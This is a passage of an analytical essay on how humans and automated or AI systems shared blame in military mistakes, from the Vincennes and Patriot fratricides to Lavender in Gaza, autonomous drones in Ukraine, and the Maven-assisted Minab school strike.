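where each *L* is the chance of seeing that sign from an attacker divided by the chance of seeing it from an airliner. A sign that is equally likely from both has an *L* of 1 and should change nobody's mind. Height is much more informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of attackers descend at this stage and only 2 per cent of airliners do. Descending then multiplies the odds of an attack by 40, while climbing multiplies them by about 0.2, so getting this one fact backwards makes an attack look about 200 times more likely than it should.

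Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the false report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an attacker at 13,000 feet could still have dived on the ship.

Fogarty found error but no negligence, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, based on leaks before the report was published, summed up the findings in its title. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the investigation faulted one officer for failing to verify what he told Rogers. But the defence secretary, in a memorandum attached to the US Department of Defense report, directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

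The crew also knew that two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark* a year earlier, before the ship fired a shot, and that the Navy had removed its captain. Fogarty listed the *Stark* incident among the influences on Rogers. A captain who has seen a colleague lose sailors and his command by waiting will need less evidence before he fires.

### Patriot's false missiles

In 2003 American crews made the opposite mistake, believing software that was wrong. Early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The crew queried the object, got no reply and fired. The object was a British Tornado returning to base, and both airmen died.

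The British board of inquiry, whose findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), named eight groups of contributory factors. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq had, and the Tornado met those criteria as it descended to land. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded one of the codes that could have identified friendly aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

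The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board also blamed "autonomous" operation, by which it meant that the battery lacked a proper connection to its headquarters, not that the machine fired on its own.

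American investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to DVIDS. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The two accounts agree on the facts, but only the British one would lead a reader to look for remedies in American software and training as well as in the British aircraft.

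Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements and called the rate unacceptable. That figure matches eleven engagements, two with friendly aircraft and nine with Iraqi missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The 18 per cent figure is closer to what a crew needs when deciding whether to believe an alarm, although the right figure would also count false alarms at which crews held fire.

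The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why such a small error rate still killed people. With so many flights, the 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so a fault that occurs once in a million observations would be expected to produce a few false targets in a month. The board described Patriot's procedures as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but poorly suit a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

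The board recommended giving operators more control, but they would still have needed something to base their decisions on. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of their skills in keeping track of other aircraft had atrophied. Bainbridge had predicted this sort of decline twenty years earlier. Automation also had benefits that a slower procedure might have lost. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly destroyed them all, and none caused damage or deaths.

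### Kunduz and Kabul

Some mistaken attacks have causes other than speed. Before dawn on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, had given the American military the hospital's coordinates.

According to the investigation that Central Command released in 2016, the intended target was an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. They believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved to a more distant orbit. From there, the aircraft's targeting system placed the coordinates in an empty field. The crew looked nearby for a building that matched the description they had received, and chose the hospital. When they flew closer, the system pointed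 to the correct building, but they kept the hospital as their target.

Ignoring the machine at that point was a terrible mistake, but they had a reason to distrust it because it had just directed them to an empty field. They sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. Staff there had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match, which a computer could have found in well under a second.

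The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed about eight hours of surveillance. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. American drone crews followed a white Corolla around the city and watched its driver load what they took for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and was loading containers of water. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

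Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias and failures of communication, and found no violation of the law of war. The analysts had made the same mistake as the commander in RAND's example of the white Jeep. White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so seeing one was weak evidence. Once the analysts suspected this one, every stop it made looked to them like part of a plot, so more hours of video led to more misinterpretation.

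Said recommended appointing people to challenge the team's assumptions before a strike. These people would need their own information, as do the officers who review software's recommendations. Someone who looked up the addresses the driver visited might have found the aid organisation's office.

### The collisions of 2017

Two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017, and 17 sailors died. Neither collision involved a decision to attack, but they show how fatigue combines with other problems in real operations. The *Fitzgerald* was crossing busy shipping lanes off Japan at night when its watch team failed to track a container ship until it was too late to avoid it.

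On the *John S. McCain*, near Singapore, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. While moving the controls between touch-screen consoles, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman announced that he had lost steering, although the steering was working at the console beside him. The crew then slowed only one propeller, which turned the ship further towards a tanker. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's announcement.

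The National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian agency that investigates American transport accidents, found that the sailors on the *McCain*'s bridge had slept less than five hours on average in the previous day. But its statement of probable cause began with the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Some of the sailors at the controls had come from another ship with a different steering system. The Government Accountability Office had found that 37 per cent of the certifications held by the crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had expired.

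It is therefore hard to say how much fatigue was to blame. Tired sailors on other ships had not collided with anything, but their ships may have had familiar controls or met less traffic. The crew might have found the missing steering in time if they had been rested, or even tired, if the screen had shown clearly who was steering. The Navy later decided to replace touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones, which sailors can read at a glance.

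### USS *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against drones and cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Shortly before 2 a.m., the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook a Super Hornet fighter coming in to land on the carrier for a cruise missile and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another Super Hornet. The crew targeted a third but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

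The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the failures that the Navy's investigators found. The cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had dropped out repeatedly. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting, and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes.

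In its public statement, as quoted by Janes, the Navy cited too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the group, and the cruiser crew's failure to speak up forcefully. These are all failures of people and organisation. But Navy officers told reporters that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

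The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire against "the totality of information available" and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy had already relieved him of command. Crowe had judged Rogers more generously, by "what was in his mind at the time". Rogers might well have failed the later standard too, because his own ship's data showed a climbing aircraft. Whether an inquiry blames human error therefore depends partly on its standard, which armed forces can change even when people perform no better or worse.

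In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Montgomery, a US Navy commander, argued that policymakers overrate human judgement and assume there will be time to use it. She imagined a destroyer in the South China Sea that is set to require an operator's permission before it fires. The crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact of supersonic missiles, and the ship is lost. The scenario is fictional, but the *Stark* shows that crews can react too late. Automatic firing would not have been a safeguard on the *Gettysburg*, however, because without a working identification system, software might have fired on the same aircraft and possibly on the third as well.

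### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The later explanation was that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

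Petrov gave his reasons in interviews years afterwards. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He thought the system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also spoke of a gut feeling and said the odds had seemed about even. By the time of the interviews he knew he had been right, so his account may make his reasoning tidier than it was. He had no power to launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and order an attack, and nobody knows whether they would have.

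Petrov's argument about the number of missiles is nevertheless a good one. A real first strike is unlikely to produce a report of exactly five missiles, and a malfunction is more likely to, so by the formula used for Flight 655 the report should lower the odds of an attack. The warning system treated each reported launch as evidence of an attack and did not check whether the whole pattern was plausible. A programmer could have added that check once someone had thought of it.

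A judgement very similar to Petrov's proved wrong at Pearl Harbor. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of approaching aircraft. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The radar had detected Japanese aircraft, which began their attack less than an hour later. Like Petrov, Tyler had a sensible reason to doubt an alarming report from new equipment. Anyone who cites Petrov as proof that people should be able to overrule machines also has to count Tyler's mistake.

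### Why "human error" is a poor measure

People who know how an event ended find it hard to judge how it looked beforehand. In experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had read the outcome of a historical conflict rated that outcome as more likely than people who hadn't read it did, and believed they would have predicted it. Said's investigators found a child visible in the Kabul video about two minutes before the strike, but Said stressed that the child was easy to miss for anyone who didn't already know to look. Hindsight can affect witnesses too. One sailor on the *Vincennes* said he couldn't get the height of 7,800 feet out of his mind, and Fogarty worked out that the airliner passed that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

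Inquiries also have to decide how far back to trace an accident's causes. The British psychologist James Reason argued that operators usually inherit faults in design, maintenance, training and management, which may go unnoticed for years until someone's slip exposes them. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had a minute to decide, but other people had already chosen the criteria for recognising missiles, sent the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived, and built a transponder that could fail without a warning. Tracing an accident back to designers and managers doesn't show that machines would have done better, because the errors were still human, although the people responsible had months to correct them.

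The American anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls human operators a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, she argues, an operator takes the blame for an automated system he barely controls, which protects the system and its makers. The aftermath of the 2017 collisions partly fits her account, since the Navy charged both captains with negligent homicide but later dropped the charges. The Patriot case doesn't fit, because nobody charged or disciplined the crew. Armed forces sometimes protect their people as well as their equipment, so the number of punishments is no better a measure of human error than the number of accidents.

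The most serious problem is that accident files leave out the accidents that people prevented. Suppose a system makes *m* dangerous errors a year without intervention, its crew catches a share *c* of them, and the crew causes *h* accidents of its own. Then

accidents = *m* × (1 − *c*) + *h*.

Take two invented crews, each working with equipment that makes 100 dangerous errors:

| | Errors the crew catches | Accidents the crew causes | Total accidents | Accidents involving a human error |
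|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good crew | 95 | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| Poor crew | 3 | 5 | 102 | 100% |
| No crew | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

In every accident involving either crew, someone made a mistake or failed to catch one, so an investigator could truthfully attribute all the accidents to human error. But the good crew prevents 90% of the accidents that would happen without it, while the poor crew makes matters slightly worse. As with the reviewing officer in the first section, a crew is worth having only if it prevents more errors than it adds. Accident investigations don't show this balance because the errors a crew catches don't cause accidents.

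The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues that work never quite matches the plan, so people constantly adjust what they do, and that these adjustments are why things usually go right as well as why they occasionally go wrong. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. A rule that stops people from adjusting may prevent one kind of accident but also stop them from averting others, as they had been doing without anyone noticing.

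Rogers had made such an adjustment by moving his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, where the officer could advise him directly. Crist called this a sound tactical decision, but it left an inexperienced officer in charge of the air-warfare console. When the system prompted this officer to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button several times. Crist thought the change had removed a check on the information reaching Rogers. The change might have looked like good leadership if the crew had recognised the airliner.

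Hollnagel's argument has the same gap as the one he criticises, because unrecorded rescues can't be counted and so he can't assume there are many. Most of the 9,999 successes may have needed no rescue, and some may have succeeded despite a human mistake that happened to do no harm. The poorly performing crew in the example could also tell stories about the three errors it caught.

Armed forces could find out more by recording decisions that don't end in an accident. Civilian pilots in the United States have reported near misses to a confidential NASA system since 1976, although voluntary reports can't reliably show how often near misses happen. Air-defence systems already record a great deal of data, so an army could log every engagement that an operator cancels and later establish what the object was. It would also have to check a sample of the engagements that operators approved, to find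 any they should have cancelled.

### What might have prevented each case

The table gives judgements of what would probably have helped, with the equipment of the time or modest improvements to it. A better link means the machine shows people what they need to know, including its own faults, and people can pass what they know back to it. These cases are famous because of how they ended, so the number of rows favouring each remedy doesn't show how often it would help in war generally.

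| Case | What would probably have helped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A better link | The data were largely right, but the main screens did not show whether the aircraft was climbing |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Less automation and a better link | The crew trusted a broad automatic classification and could not see the wider air picture |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Less automation and a better link | The system classified a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, and batteries shared too little information to correct such errors reliably |
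| Kunduz, 2015 | More automation | Software could have compared the coordinates with the list of protected sites before the gunship fired |
| Kabul, 2021 | None of these by itself | The team needed people with independent information to challenge its first belief |
| *Fitzgerald*, 2017 | Some more automation | An automatic collision warning might have alerted the watch, though sleep and training mattered at least as much |
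| *John S. McCain*, 2017 | A better link | The steering worked, but the crew did not know which console controlled it |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | A better link | The crew did not know that the identification system had failed |
| Petrov, 1983 | Less automation, as was already the case | An automatic response would have acted on a false warning that Petrov had reasons to doubt |

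## What recent wars show about AI and human decisions

Admiral Fogarty could check his witnesses' accounts against the tapes from the *Vincennes*. For the AI systems in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, outsiders have only interviews with unnamed officers, official denials and some wreckage. From these they can work out roughly what people decided and what software decided, but they can rarely tell how often either was wrong.

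### Gaza

Israel has used at least two systems that recommend targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender rates people. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the armed forces until January 2023, said that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war Gospel found 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. He was praising a project he had overseen, and the two figures are not directly comparable, because analysts had studied the 50 targets for months while the system produced the 100 in a day.

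Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, in April 2024. They described a process with five steps:

1. Engineers trained the software on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad.
2. The software looked for similar features in data on most of Gaza's population, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.
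3. Commanders chose the score above which a man counted as a target.
4. An officer checked the recommendation.
5. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when the man entered his home, where the air force often bombed him.

At its peak, the list had 37,000 names. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then let staff use the list without routinely examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women.

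If nine in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, checking that a target was male could catch at most a tenth of the errors, however long the officer spent on it. He needed a more useful check as well as more time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, which 50 officers working ten hours a day could have finished in under two weeks. Nothing in the software required the hurry, so it was commanders who chose it in the first weeks of a war.

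The Israeli military denied the central claim in 2024, saying it had no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. According to Outlook India's summary of the official position, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

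Much of this denial is compatible with the officers' testimony, since it describes the procedure and they described how people followed it. But the two accounts conflict on whether the software rated people as likely militants. The Guardian found a recording of a February 2023 talk that gives the officers some support on that point. In it, the colonel who ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that starts with known members of a group and ranks other people by how closely they resemble those members. He also said that people made the final decisions.

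Later accounts put more of the blame on commanders. Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Their source, cited in a footnote, is a Washington Post article from December 2024. The same month, the New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed that day, but said its forces had followed the law.

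The two accounts conflict less than Kahn and colleagues suggest. The officers in Abraham's account also said that commanders moved the threshold, that lowering it brought in policemen and civil defence workers, and that the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilian deaths. The main disagreement is about how long officers spent on each name, and no published record settles it.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, links Lavender's errors to the high number of civilian deaths in Gaza. A rough formula helps to judge how much they could have contributed. If a force carries out *N* strikes, a share *e* of them aim at someone who is not a fighter, and each strike kills an average of *b* bystanders, then

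civilians killed = *N* × (*e* + *b*).

If 1,000 strikes had the 10 per cent error rate that the officers reported and killed an average of three bystanders each, a figure invented for illustration, they would kill 3,100 civilians. Of these, 100 would be people the software had wrongly marked as militants. Halving the error rate would save 50 people, while rules that cut the average to one bystander would save 2,000. If the real average was anywhere near three, the commanders' rules mattered far more than the software's mistakes about who was a militant.

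This does not rule out the software as a cause, because it also affected the other two terms. A longer list of targets allows more strikes, and a program that reports when a man has come home to his family leads to strikes with more bystanders present. People chose to use the software that way, but they could not have tracked thousands of men to their homes without it.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

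In Ukraine, the most common use of AI in weapons is terminal guidance, which steers a small attack drone through the last part of its flight. The operator otherwise steers by watching live video over a radio link. That link is often weakest in the last few hundred metres, where the enemy has placed jammers and trees or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and software follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into it, even if the video is lost for good. The software also spares the operator the hardest part of the flying. Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, describes such drones as increasingly common at the front.

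The best public figures on whether this works are estimates. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60–80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated that year that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The table is based on the midpoints of her ranges and the assumption that each drone succeeds or fails independently.

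| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one drone hits | 15% | 75% |
| Average number of drones per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Drones needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit | 15 | 2 |

The true gain from guidance may well be smaller than reported, though an army short of trained operators would want it even if the gain were half as large. Nobody seems to have assigned guided and unguided drones at random to comparable missions, and the units that get new equipment first may be better trained or choose easier targets. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, whose company makes semi-autonomous drones, said that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets because they were camouflaged. If software could lock on to 45 per cent of targets and hit 75 per cent of those, it would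 hit about 34 per cent overall, which is more than 15 per cent but well below 75.

This kind of guidance leaves the choice of target with a person. It makes the drone more likely to hit whatever the operator marked, even if he mistook an ambulance for an army truck. If the video fails and someone then walks into the drone's path, he can't call off the attack. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and can't be jammed. The operator can therefore still call off the attack, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

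Ukraine has given software more of the work of intercepting drones. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that new interceptors could carry out much of an interception by themselves once an operator had chosen an incoming drone and given the order, according to Outlook India. A Shahed-type attack drone has nobody on board, so a mistake is less likely to kill anyone, unless the interceptor hits a manned aircraft.

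Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian forces tested autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. After someone switched on a "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Gizmodo reports that the drone had been heading for propane tanks. The New York Times investigated the attack with help from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. They concluded that operators had sent the drone towards this petrol station and that software had then picked the object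 to hit, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

The drone's wreckage contained a camera and a small computer but no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си*. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the computer was a civilian Nvidia Jetson Orin and that its object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua adds that the drones in this series of attacks flew in a group and emitted no radio signals, so the defenders had no link to jam.

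The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It is weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone without an antenna could also fly to a spot that someone had marked beforehand on a stored image. The second conclusion depends on the recognition code and on where the drone was heading, and the published accounts are more cautious about it. According to them, the software appeared to choose its target by sight and probably chose the tanks. Russia has not confirmed any of this.

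If the investigators are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon as most people define one. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) accurately describes the last part of the flight as "fully autonomous", but the phrase leaves out the most important decision, which was people's choice to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it fuels an army, but someone had to judge whether it did, and the danger to customers, before launch. The software's only known mistake was to hit a wall instead of the station's tanks, and hitting the tanks might have killed more people.

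An operator with a video link might have seen customers and turned away. But a human in the loop protects civilians only if he wants to spare them. In 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on their screens, and it called the killings crimes against humanity.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts think the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. There may have been earlier deaths that nobody traced. Ukrainian authorities say Russia had been testing such drones around the city since May, and an explosion often destroys the computer that would show whether a human chose the target.

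### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the attack with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and intercepted signals, and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

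In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes, according to people involved in a Pentagon inquiry who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The number of staff needed may have fallen just as sharply. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people using Maven in an American corps performed about as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

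Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the systems helped his staff process vast amounts of information while people made the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. It is unclear how much time they had for each decision. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds per decision, but this assumes that a single team approved the strikes one after another on the day. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per decision, and planners had picked many of the targets before the war began.

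Maven often misidentifies objects. Military Times puts its accuracy at roughly 60 per cent. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, falling to less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer versions may do better. But a staff could accept software that is worse than a soldier at spotting tanks if it saved enough time by gathering the evidence and keeping track of which aircraft would hit which target.

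A faster pace of attack raises the risk of hitting civilians by mistake, even if the quality of each decision stays the same. Suppose that one site in every 1,000 on a target list is really a school or a clinic that every check has missed. A force that attacks 50 sites has a 5 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. A force that attacks 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. To attack twenty times as many targets without killing more civilians by mistake, a force would have to cut its error rate to about one-twentieth.

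### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

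The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database military planners use for targeting. That database still listed the site as military when staff loaded it into Maven. As at Kunduz, another part of the same government had information that could have saved the people inside.

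The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so its findings are known only from unnamed officials. The officials blamed a series of smaller failures. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that work on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. The officials could not say whether a review by them would have caught the error.

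They also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the old data.

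The database entry was wrong before Maven processed it, so AI did not create the error. People involved in the inquiry say that Maven recommended the site as one of the targets for the first day. The software therefore probably helped to move the site up the list, but no public evidence shows that it decided to attack a school. The most damaging part of the account is that staff seem to have left a check to a program that did not perform it. The experiments described earlier, on people who accept a machine's wrong answer, don't quite cover this. Here the machine gave no warning, and people took that as a sign that someone or something had checked.

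A similar mistake in 1999 suggests the school might have been on the list even without AI. During NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office but had located it wrongly, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at an address it had left years earlier. An intelligence officer doubted the location and made calls about it, but the mission went ahead. This was the only target the agency proposed in the whole war, so a heavy workload can't have been the main cause.

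After the strike on Minab, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told reporters that it had already caught some anomalies. This account comes from the company's side, and nobody has said how many false alarms the function raises or how many errors it misses. But tired people are bad at dull, urgent work like comparing old and new satellite images of 1,000 sites. More automation might have saved the school if someone had thought to ask for it and a person had then looked at what it flagged.

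The UN mission found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm what the building was before attacking it, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another the same day, in Lamerd, were war crimes. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The duty to verify a target is the same whether a clerk or a program proposed it, so what Maven did makes little difference to that duty. The Pentagon has not published its conclusions, and a spokesperson said in September that the strike was still under investigation.

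### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026).

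The analyst worked for a special operations command in Hawaii. According to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources said the military began planning to intercept the ship. Two said armed troops were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found out how the analyst had made it. One source said it "almost started a war".

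People caught the error, but only after the analyst and everyone who planned the operation had missed it. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers trust the standard form because it normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence, but here a program produced the form without that review. An officer who received the chatbot's raw answer would probably have asked where it came from. The easiest remedy is a rule that every report must name its sources and mark which conclusions came from a machine. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that, according to officials, the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

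CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Keating points out that the story doesn't explain how officials discovered the error. It matters whether a routine check found it or someone happened to be curious, because only a routine check can be relied on next time.

American intelligence has made nearly the same mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States was convinced that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The error lasted much longer than the one in 2026 but was less dangerous, because diplomats had arranged the search before anyone opened a container. In 2026 the chatbot may have saved the analyst a few days of work, but the danger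 came from commanders who were ready to board the ship before anyone had checked the report.

### Separating the software from the rules

Every witness in these cases has an interest at stake. An officer who calls himself a rubber stamp blames the software or his superiors for what he approved. Palantir has contracts to defend, Ukraine wants its allies to stop Western chips from reaching Russia, and an American official who opposed cuts to the civilian-harm teams has a reason to say that the cuts killed children. None of them is necessarily lying, but statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Examples are the Israeli military's admission that it changed its rules and the American officials' statement that some Pentagon staff knew within hours whose missiles had hit the school.

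Even honest witnesses could not say how many deaths AI caused, because in both Gaza and Iran the software became faster or more widely used at about the same time as commanders relaxed the rules or reduced the checks. In an invented example of this difficulty, fast targeting allows ten times as many strikes, and loose rules allow six times as many civilian deaths per strike.

| Civilians killed | Strict rules (0.5 per strike) | Loose rules (3 per strike) |
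|---|---|---|
| Slow targeting (100 strikes) | 50 | 300 |
| Fast targeting (1,000 strikes) | 500 | 3,000 |

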